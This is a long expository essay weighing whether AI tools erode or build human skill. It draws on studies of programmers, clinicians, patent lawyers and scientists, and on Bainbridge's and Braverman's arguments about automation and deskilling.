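# Deskilling and upskilling from AI: weighing the skills a society gains against those it loses

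## What deskilling and upskilling mean

Deskilling is a fall in skill, and upskilling is a rise. Economists and sociologists have long used the words for jobs. A new machine deskills a job if the work it leaves to people takes less ability than before. Psychologists and doctors use the words for people, who lose abilities they stop practising or gain ones they never had. Both uses have become more common since large language models, programs that write text and computer code on request, took over parts of work that people spend years learning. People disagree about whether a society that hands over such work ends up with more skill or less, partly because they use one word for several things.

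In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students built one feature unaided and the other with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code inside the programmer's editor. Thirteen automated tests checked each feature. One student (P36) passed all 13 with Copilot by pasting in its first answer, which happened to be correct. P36 then scored 5 out of 15 on a quiz about how the application worked.

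P36's perfect result is an example of assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI tool available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the tool. The group passed an average of 4.2 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Its quiz scores averaged 7.9 out of 15 after the unaided round and 7.3 after the Copilot round, a difference that chance could easily produce in so small a group. This doesn't prove that Copilot reduced anyone's understanding. But the group passed 71% more tests with no measurable gain in understanding, even though everyone did the Copilot round second and already knew the application by then.

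A quiz measures unassisted performance only indirectly. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested something closer to what a programmer faces when the AI fails. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and produced another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors unaided. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had made with AI and 66.9% in the unseen code. They had spent nearly 25 minutes on the program they wrote themselves and about 14 and a half on the one they made with AI. Using the chatbot saved them about ten minutes but left them understanding the code less well, and whether that was a bad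 tradeoff depends on how often somebody has to fix such code without AI. The programs were tiny, and three participants who noticed little or no difference in their understanding expected one to appear in larger projects.

### A person's skill, a job's demands and a society's abilities

In the most familiar sense, a skill belongs to a person. *What is Skill* (Green, 2021) treats it as a personal quality that is productive, because using it creates value, and expandable, because training increases it.

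Jobs also have skill requirements, meaning the level and range of ability they demand of whoever holds them. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) define deskilling by this requirement, as a change that leaves people with work requiring less skill than the original job did. In a 1983 study of male printworkers, the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn had already distinguished the worker's skill from the skill the job demands. She observes that the two may not match, in a passage that the blog essay *work skills* (2005) reproduces. She adds a political sense of skill, which is the skill that a group of workers can successfully defend against employers and rival groups. This sense bears more on pay and status than on what anyone can do.

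A firm or a society can also have a skill if one of its members has it. This sense gets less attention than the other two, but it matters most when a tool fails.

The three can change separately. In an experiment that Crowston and Bolici describe, Campero and colleagues gave an AI tool to 50 people who were not programmers and asked them to reproduce a web page. Of these, 95% finished in about the same time as professional programmers. Building such a page now required less skill, but the professionals could still build it by hand as well as before. They stood to lose some of their pay as that ability became less scarce.

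Crowston and Bolici also recount a case, studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which the ability itself disappeared. A company relied so heavily on its accounting software that its accountants could no longer carry out one process without it. The loss could go unnoticed until the company switched to a less automated system, and disruption followed. Carrying out the process without the software had become a reserve skill, one that people rarely use but need when the usual tool fails. If the company had kept two accountants in practice, it would have kept the skill even though almost all its accountants had lost it, provided that those two could handle the workload and trained successors.

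The same result can be called deskilling or upskilling, depending on which sense of the terms is used. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested useful documents during chats. Novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive, while experienced ones gained very little. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling, since an agent no longer needs to be as skilled to perform well. A manager could call it upskilling. The 34% gain is in performance with the assistant, and it alone doesn't show how the novices would do without it.

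### Atrophy, never-skilling and mis-skilling

A person can end up without a skill in more than one way. The usual distinctions come from medical education, where trainees now learn alongside AI. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguish between losing skills a clinician once had, failing to develop essential ones, and having wrong behaviour reinforced by an AI's errors or bias.

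Deskilling can mean the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Because the word also describes changes to jobs, "skill atrophy" is a clearer name for this loss. Natali and colleagues (2025) note that it is also called skill decay or skill fade. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Natali and colleagues call much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". Mis-skilling is learning a tool's errors as if they were correct.

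Real cases can be hard to classify. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This looks like never-skilling, though the resident may simply have read that one note carelessly. The paper also cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses when they saw misleading AI explanations than when they saw none, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. The students took on the tool's errors while using it, which would be mis-skilling if they kept making the same mistakes later without AI.

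The distinction also determines what evidence researchers need. They can detect atrophy by testing the same people before and after a period of AI use. That design works badly for never-skilling, because beginners have little skill to lose and may even improve, though less than they would have by practicing without AI. To measure that shortfall, researchers need a comparable group who learned without AI. Mis-skilling can go undetected in both designs if the test includes only problems that the AI gets right.

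### Performance, learning and useful difficulty

People could perform well without learning long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that carries over to new situations. Performance is what a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and it fluctuates. The review collects experiments in which learning and performance move in opposite directions.

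In one study, Shea and Morgan had people learn three patterns of arm movement, each of which meant knocking over small barriers in a set order. One group practised each pattern 18 times in a row, while the other did the same number of trials with the patterns mixed at random. The first group was faster throughout practice. But on a test ten days later that mixed the patterns, the second group did far better, and the first seemed to have learned almost nothing.

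Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, report a similar result from school mathematics. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, students learned to calculate the volumes of unusual solids. Those who worked through one type of solid at a time did better during practice than those who worked through the types in mixed order. But a week later they solved 20% of new problems, compared with 63% for the mixed-order group.

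Bjork and Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles like these, as well as for spacing out practice and testing oneself instead of rereading. Their explanation distinguishes retrieval strength, which is how easily a person can call something to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is connected to the rest of what the person knows. Easy practice raises retrieval strength quickly but does little for storage strength. On this theory, storage strength also speeds relearning, which would give a person with an atrophied skill an advantage over someone who never had it. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to overcome it.

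The finding from this research most relevant to AI is that people remember an answer better in the long run if they produce it themselves than if they are given it. When they look up something they could have worked out, they miss a chance to learn. A chatbot makes looking things up nearly effortless, and it supplies whole solutions as well as facts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws the natural inference that if an assistant does the effortful parts of a task, it also takes away the opportunities to form skill. This is a prediction from experiments on barriers and geometry, none of which involved AI. Testing it requires assessing people without the tool, as Shen and Tamkin did with programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Ideally the test should also come well after practice, since good performance minutes afterward may not reflect lasting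 learning.

Learners' own impressions are a doubtful substitute for such tests. When Kornell and Bjork taught people to recognise painters' styles, most participants learned better from a mixture of artists' works, but most believed they had learned better from seeing one artist's works in a row. Programmers may judge themselves more accurately, since in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, those who rated their understanding of a program higher found its errors faster.

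Psychologists use a broader term, cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) apply it to physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. With AI, it means handing over part of one's remembering or reasoning, which a person can also hand to a colleague. Offloading is not in itself a loss. Abdulnour and colleagues note that offloading rote tasks leaves working memory free for harder ones, but they worry about trainees who offload clinical reasoning.

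Offloading also harms memory less when people expect to need the information later. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved immediate results but worsened scores on a surprise memory test. When participants had to offload but knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared.

### Why the question is comparative

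People now offload much skilled work to AI. Fan draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic built from more than four million conversations with its assistant. Skilled professionals account for much of the use. About 57% of all use is augmentation, in which a person works with the AI on a task, and 43% is automation. Roughly one conversation in eight is about coursework. In medicine, a 2026 survey by Benton and colleagues, cited by Tsim and colleagues, found that 85.5% of graduate trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, while 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI. These figures show that people are handing work over to AI, but they don't measure what the same people can do without it.

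A list of lost skills also wouldn't settle whether a society is worse off, because people often lose some skills while gaining others. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior software developers, found in 12 of 13 accounts that AI now answers the questions about syntax and choice of library that juniors used to ask. They still ask senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Most participants also said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. A junior developer could therefore become worse at one part of the job while spending more thought on another, though interviews cannot show how much of either is happening.

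Gains and losses can also fall on different people, as with the support agents, and at different times. A task is finished today, but a shortage of people able to repair the work may take years to show. People also forget skills, or never learn them, even without AI. Net skill change is therefore the skills a population gains minus those it loses, compared with what would have happened without AI. Calculating it also requires stating how much each skill counts, because remembering syntax and judging a design have no common unit.

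Sociologists faced a version of this problem with earlier machines. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, sorted predictions about the skill level of work into upgrading, downgrading and little net change. Studies of whole economies suggested little net change, while case studies of particular sectors found larger increases and decreases in skill. Both can be right, because increases and decreases offset each other in an average.

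There are three competing views of how AI will affect people's skills. The first is that AI will degrade human expertise, because experienced people will fall out of practice and beginners will never get any practice. This view owes much to Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. The second is that AI will take over duller work and free people to learn more interesting and valuable skills. The third is that the outcome depends on which skills people lose and on how employers, teachers and designers arrange the work, rather than on the technology alone.

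## The case that AI will degrade human expertise

People who expect AI to degrade human expertise make four claims, usually starting with lost practice. People lose skills they don't use. Automation takes away their practice but still leaves them the hardest cases. Employers have little reason to prevent this, because less skilled labour is cheaper and easier to control. And people can't escape by moving up into interpretation and judgement, as many did after earlier waves of automation, because AI does that work too. These claims support one another, but some could be true without the rest.

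### Skills decay without practice

The argument from disuse has three premises: people gradually lose skills they stop using, they stop practising a task when AI does it for them, and nothing else in their lives supplies the missing practice. If all three hold, people get worse at working without AI while their performance with it stays high, so they and their employers may not notice the loss. The argument applies even when the AI is good, because a better tool does more of the work and leaves people less to practise on.

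People find it harder to recall what they rarely use, so memory research supports the claim about decay. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, cites Rinta-Kahila's accountants, who had come to depend on their software. It also cites endoscopists who, after they began using AI, found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which firms adopt a tool because it is efficient, their staff lose skill, and the staff then rely on the tool more. A small initial loss could grow this way without anyone choosing it.

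Many workers believe they are already losing skills or soon will, though the evidence for this comes from self-reports rather than tests. HR Dive (2026) reports a survey by GoTo, an information technology firm, in which half of employees said they depended too much on AI at work, and 46% of Generation Z workers said relying on it had made them less intelligent. In a survey of US health-care workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

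The premise that nothing replaces the lost practice is the easiest to dispute. People can practise deliberately, and they can lose some skills without much harm. Satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their own way, and many drivers would consider that a fair trade. Even Kevin Crowston, an information scientist who worries about deskilling, tells Lenharo he hopes awareness of the problem will lead people to consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over. People may also quickly regain a skill that has faded.

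To settle this, researchers would have to compare the unassisted performance of experienced people who had used AI for months with that of similar people who had not, and then measure how long the AI users took to regain any lost skill. A doctor who is back to normal after a week of practice has lost much less than one who needs a year.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people the hard work, which would make lost practice matter more. She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which operators control a continuous process. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. In particular, they must watch the automatic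 system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how far and when to adjust, so a former expert who has since only watched may handle the controls like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so the job then demands more skill than it did on an ordinary day before automation.

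Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the plant behaves. According to Bainbridge, people acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of the time, and there was some concern that these systems were "riding on their skills". In this report's terms, those operators faced skill atrophy, while later generations, who would never have run a plant by hand, faced never-skilling.

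Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

Bainbridge thought that just watching the system was in some ways worse, though it may look easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators must check the computer's decisions, even though the company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than they do.

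The same reasoning applies to office work with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, warn against thinking hard only when the stakes are high. People who let AI handle routine work without checking it will face important cases without the practice that routine work used to give them.

The best reply comes from Bainbridge herself, who suggested that employers restore the lost practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and "if this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Where stopping is simple and costs little, the plant can shut itself down, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. Much office work can also be paused, since a contract can usually wait until morning. Some operators even want the practice. At one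 plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

These remedies cost money, and simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The remedies also become more necessary as the machine improves, because operators who step in less often get less practice from their ordinary work. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

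Whether Bainbridge's argument applies to AI depends on how often people must take over from it, how much warning they get, and whether occasional practice keeps them skilled enough to do so. If AI handled the exceptional cases better than people do, nobody would need to take over, and the argument would be much weaker.

### Braverman and the control of work

Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that managers have reason to remove skill on purpose, unlike Bainbridge's designers, who remove it by accident. He was a Marxist and started from the premise that employers buy workers' time, but how much gets done in that time depends partly on the workers. He held that employers want to pay less for labour and control its pace, that splitting up a skilled job achieves both, and that competition pushes them all to do it. Workers who know only a fragment of the job are easier to replace,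 so they have less bargaining power.

The saving on pay is known as the Babbage principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. A craftsman who can do every step of making a pin must be paid the wage for the hardest step, even while doing the easiest. Babbage's figures for one kind of pin implied that employing only such craftsmen would more than double the cost of labour, even if they worked just as fast. Braverman gives a later example from American meatpacking, which divided workers into more than thirty specialities paid between 16 and 50 cents an hour. Men paid 50 cents did only the most delicate cutting of the hide or split the backbone, while a man paid 20 cents pulled off the tail.

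Splitting a job doesn't by itself give managers control, because the workers may still know best how to do each part. Braverman found a method for transferring that knowledge to managers in the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor counted twelve variables that affected a cut on a lathe, including speed, depth and the shape of the tool. Machinists set them by experience. Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best settings. He then required his machinists to follow instructions based on it. Managers now did the planning and machinists carried it out, a division that Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost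 all the machines.

This kind of deskilling means that a job requires less skill, which can happen without workers losing any ability. Braverman's argument could therefore be right even if the argument that skills fade from disuse were wrong.

Several writers have recently applied the deskilling argument to AI. O'Connor's *Training AI models might be the chance for a workplace power play* begins with Taylor sending managers with stopwatches to extract what factory workers knew. An AI model trained on records of how skilled people work could gather such knowledge much faster. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* responds to Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, who described running five copies of it at once, switching between them to give instructions and check results. Newport argues that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code,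 so this change would leave software with fewer and worse-paid jobs and mainly benefit the technology companies. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) predicts that white-collar workers will end up overseeing and improving the tools meant to replace them.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model that doesn't assume managers want control. In the model, a firm chooses how much its workers need to know, and workers refer some problems to experts. As the AI improves, the firm does best by requiring its workers to know less. Under some conditions, this at first sends so many problems to the experts that each can support fewer workers, though the effect reverses once the AI is good enough. The result is theoretical, but it shows that ordinary cost-cutting could be enough to make firms require less knowledge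 of their workers.

Braverman's critics reply that managers want profit, and control is only one way to get it. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, describe Andrew Friedman's distinction between direct control and "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom because their initiative is useful. On this view, an employer who profits from good judgement has a reason to pay for it. One reader of Newport's essay similarly expects that programmers who can direct dozens of agents well will be scarce and will earn more. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that, despite his reputation, Braverman himself rejected the idea that capitalism steadily pushes workers into ever simpler jobs.

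Others accept that employers can use AI against workers but blame the balance of power rather than the technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that the same tools could raise pay or make jobs easier if workers had more bargaining power. Early signs suggest that workers are not getting much of the gain. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an analysis of 321 occupations, in which real wage growth after 2023 slowed by 6.7 percentage points in those most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment did not change significantly. Braverman would have predicted the slower wage growth, but wages can stagnate without any change in skill. Testing his argument requires evidence on whether employers who adopt AI start to require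 less ability for the same job, and whether pay falls when they do.

### Whether AI differs from earlier tools

Taylor answered the complaint that he was degrading his workers by saying that labourers would rise to do much of the machinist's old work, and machinists would rise to something better, with many becoming foremen. Braverman replied that this happened for some people while industry was growing, and that it hid a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole. But both men assumed that people had to do the planning.

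The newest argument for degradation is that generative AI may leave most people without harder work to move into. When earlier machines took over physical or routine work, people could move into interpreting, reasoning and deciding, but generative AI now does much of that work too. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of the accountants, tells Lenharo that generative AI is "the first technology that automates various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, observe that for now generative AI puts less pressure on craftspeople's physical skills than on knowledge work done at a computer.

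AI may also interfere with learning the harder work. Crowston tells Lenharo of an "odd disconnect between performance and learning", in which people perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI, but they are not developing those skills themselves". Someone who asks a chatbot for a whole analysis can even skip deciding what to calculate, which an accountant with a calculator still had to do.

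A survey by Lee and colleagues has done much to spread this worry. They collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people who used it there at least once a week. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. For each example, they also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. Most answers for every activity reported less effort with AI, from 79% for comprehension to 55% for evaluation. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of participants' confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

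All of this is self-reported. The researchers asked people whether they had thought critically and never tested how well they could think without AI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that less effort might mean people thought less, or that they thought just as much with better support. The survey also can't show whether trusting the AI made people less critical, or whether people trusted it with tasks that needed little thought. Some participants described such tasks, including social media posts and meeting summaries.

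People have claimed before that a new technology was different, but this history is weak evidence about AI, since none of the earlier tools could draft a legal argument or find the fault in a program. Lee and colleagues recall that Socrates objected to writing, the monk Trithemius to printing and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* describes Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel *Player Piano*, in which an engineer foresees machines that "devalue human thinking", and calls most fears of mass unemployment from automation at the time exaggerated.

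A better reply is that people can still move to higher-level work. Lee and colleagues found that effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. Evaluation took more effort with AI in about 16% of examples, compared with roughly 5% or less for the other activities. Setting goals and judging results could become the main skills of knowledge work, much as programmers stopped writing machine code and turned to larger problems.

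Bainbridge's objection applies here again, because judging a result takes knowledge that people used to gain by producing such results themselves. In the survey, 58 participants described obstacles to checking the AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject. The argument that AI differs in kind therefore depends on whether people who hand over their reasoning go on to do harder work, whether they get better at that work as measured without the AI, and whether they keep it as the AI improves.

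## The case that AI frees people for more interesting learning

Many people instead think AI will take over the duller parts of work and leave people free to learn things they never had time for. They differ in how confident they are. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) distinguishes "market optimists", such as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who think AI will probably create plenty of new work, from "conditional optimists", who think this is possible but not assured. Tawil puts David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the second group.

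These labels describe jobs, and an economy could have plenty of jobs that teach people very little. Optimists about skills argue instead that people will spend the time they save on harder work, that AI makes it easier to enter a new field, that it can give each learner an attentive tutor, and that new tools create kinds of expertise nobody could have predicted.

### Spending saved time on harder work

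Technologists such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expect AI to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". If they are right, people could hand over almost any tedious mental task to it. The philosopher Kevin Vallier, in *On the Noble Uses of AI*, gives the example of a researcher who used to spend hours hunting for sources and can now spend them thinking about what the sources mean. Vallier accepts that some abilities will fade. Calculators weakened people's mental arithmetic, but he thinks mathematicians are better at mathematics than ever because they gave up tedious work and took on harder problems.

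Something like this happened when offices got computers. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argues that computers let professionals spend less time gathering information and more time interpreting it, which made their judgement more accurate and more valuable. But computers also automated much clerical and production work, and many of the people whose skills lost value did not share in these gains.

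The most direct recent evidence on how people use the time AI saves them is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. That average includes only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all scientists would be lower. Many of the researchers work for Google, and they recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

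More research isn't necessarily harder or more interesting research. Codreanu tells Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and 45 minutes. Some of this checking is skilled work, such as a biologist testing a predicted protein in the laboratory, but some is a new kind of drudgery, such as looking up references to see whether they exist.

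The survey also gives some idea of what scientists do with the rest. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined how good those hypotheses were. Most respondents thought AI was making research in their fields broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. The second answer probably deserves more weight, since people know their own projects better than their field.

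The argument also assumes that people hand over the dull parts of their work to AI and keep the interesting ones. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But when exploring research directions, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, which few of them would consider dull work. They did stay more involved in requests that needed greater scientific expertise, following up on these more often.

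### Entering a new field

Autor's main argument is that AI could guide more people through difficult decisions, letting them do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors. Expertise commands high pay when it is necessary and scarce, and it is often scarce because it takes years of supervised practice to acquire. Autor hopes that AI used this way will "extend the relevance, reach and value of human expertise" and rebuild the middle-skill jobs that computers and foreign competition destroyed. He says this is attainable, but he does not offer it as a forecast.

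Autor's main example is nurse practitioners, and it does not involve AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only doctors used to do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped them make good decisions, but Autor gives more credit to new training programmes, a system of certification and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over the rules. This is a case of upskilling, since nurse practitioners have the skills themselves, but they got those skills by studying for a degree, and better tools would not have been enough.

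Autor does not expect AI to let untrained people do expert work. He imagines replacing an old fuse box with the help of a YouTube video, though he has never used electrician's pliers. If his fuse box differs from the one in the video, he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely. On this view, AI helps people enter a field close to their own much more than it helps them enter their first field.

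Software developers report moving into neighbouring fields in this way. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey that asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 answers analysed, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach. About two-thirds of these involved knowledge, skill or capacity that the developer lacked. One developer who had worked only on the back end, the part of a program that users don't see, could now build whole features. Another had depended entirely on colleagues for data analysis. The remaining third described work that the developers could have done but had never thought worth the effort.

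A larger group, 45%, described doing familiar work faster, even though the question was about things they couldn't do before. Another 12.4% described new kinds of work that exist because of AI, and the rest named no specific task. Some developers used the time they saved as optimists would hope. One reported spending more of it on design decisions and "higher-value engineering problems". Another said they spent most of the day testing and reviewing the work of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and were looking for ways to automate that too.

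Only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers invited replied, and 89% of those in the final sample said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit", so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, but better tools don't make self-reports more reliable.

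Experiments show that AI helps people with less training produce better work. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes one in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. As with the customer-support agents, though, this is how well people performed with AI's help, which may be all an employer wants.

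### A tutor for every learner

Individual teaching is expensive, so most learners share a teacher with a whole class. Educators such as Sal Khan, who founded the online school Khan Academy, hope AI can give every student a personal tutor. Autor also lists free tutoring for "struggling learners and precocious autodidacts" among the things AI can provide.

The theory behind this comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose work Choudhuri and colleagues apply to AI. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks that learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. A good tutor sets tasks in this range, gives less help as the learner improves, and finally leaves the learner to do the task alone. A textbook can't adjust to the reader, and a teacher with thirty pupils can adjust to only a few at a time, but a chatbot could adjust to every pupil at any hour.

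AI also spares people the embarrassment of asking colleagues for help. One Microsoft developer could now learn and solve problems "without bothering my boss or my peers". Another had AI set out a course of learning steps and challenges, and said that learning this way hadn't been feasible before. But when people ask their colleagues less, those colleagues have fewer chances to notice what the learner has misunderstood.

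The hardest part for an AI tutor may be giving less help over time. Vallier describes a "study mode" in which the AI asks questions and corrects misconceptions instead of simply giving the solution. But a frustrated student can usually leave that mode and ask for the answer, which a good human tutor is less likely to give. How much students learn from an AI tutor may depend heavily on whether they want to learn or mainly want to finish their homework.

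### Expertise nobody could have listed

A tally of skills gained and lost that is drawn up in advance will tend to exaggerate the net loss, because people can list the skills they are about to lose but not the ones that don't exist yet. Autor points out that nobody needed electricians until electricity came into use, or telephone operators until there was a telephone network. Some tools make expertise obsolete, as navigation apps did to London cab drivers' memorised knowledge of the streets, but others make new expertise possible. Without radar, satellite positioning and two-way radios, air traffic controllers "could do little more than squint at the sky". According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

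The new kinds of work in the Microsoft survey may be early examples. Developers described directing teams of agents, writing tests to determine when an agent has finished, and organising the information that agents need. One was building a tool to split very large code changes into smaller groups for people to review, because colleagues could now generate a change affecting 90 files.

It is too early to tell how much expertise this work requires. Newport's low estimate would be wrong if managing agents took years to learn and experienced people did it much better than beginners. The work may also be short-lived. Much of it exists because AI can't reliably judge its own output, and a better model may need less supervision. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects future jobs to be "radically different". If so, people would have to keep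 learning, but what they learn may not stay useful for long.

History gives some reason to expect new expertise, but Autor concedes that it doesn't guarantee there will be enough of it, or that the people who lose out will acquire it. No economic law makes new work keep pace with automation, and he cites recent evidence that automation has been moving faster.

### Whether freed time turns into learning

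The main objection to this argument is that people may not spend the freed time learning. An employer who sees that a task now takes half as long may assign twice as many tasks. One Microsoft developer used to work on one thing at a time and now works on two or three while waiting for the AI to respond. This increases output but leaves no obvious time to study. Vallier admits that people may not use their freedom well, and that AI can "seduce us into passivity".

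Even people who take on new work may only be borrowing the AI's skills, as Crowston fears. Choudhuri and colleagues write that developers first gain "reach, which is not yet understanding". Unless developers take the time to understand the AI's solution, they will need the same help next time and will be no better at telling whether the answer is right. The researchers warn that developers who skip this step could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer follow.

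Autor has since helped test this. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave a random two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting assistant for three months. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the results in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. After 90 days, access to the assistant had raised the quality of drafts by 0.38 standard deviations, as judged by outside patent attorneys who didn't know who had used it. When the researchers then tested the lawyers' judgement without the tool, those with at least seven years' experience had improved on average, but the juniors had not.

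Autor concluded that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Google built the assistant, ran the study and employs his six co-authors, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding of better drafts. There is less reason to be cautious about the finding on juniors, because it does little to help sell the product.

Optimists can reply that the experienced lawyers became better at working without AI after using it for three months, so handing over work does not always weaken people. The result also fits Autor's earlier claim that AI helps people who already have a foundation, though it makes his hope of spreading expertise more widely look harder to achieve.

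Proponents can also ask what people would have learned without AI. One Microsoft developer who never had time to learn front-end tools now contributes to the front end, the part of a program that users see. Even a shallow understanding is a gain if the alternative was none. And some tasks aren't worth learning. Another developer got AI to write a script for tedious website updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand and otherwise would never have been made.

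What people learn also depends on how they use AI. Vallier compares two patients with the same diagnosis. One asks an AI which treatment to choose and follows its advice. The other reads the research the AI finds, writes down questions and takes them to her doctor. She may get slower at reading medical papers, but she gets practice weighing evidence.

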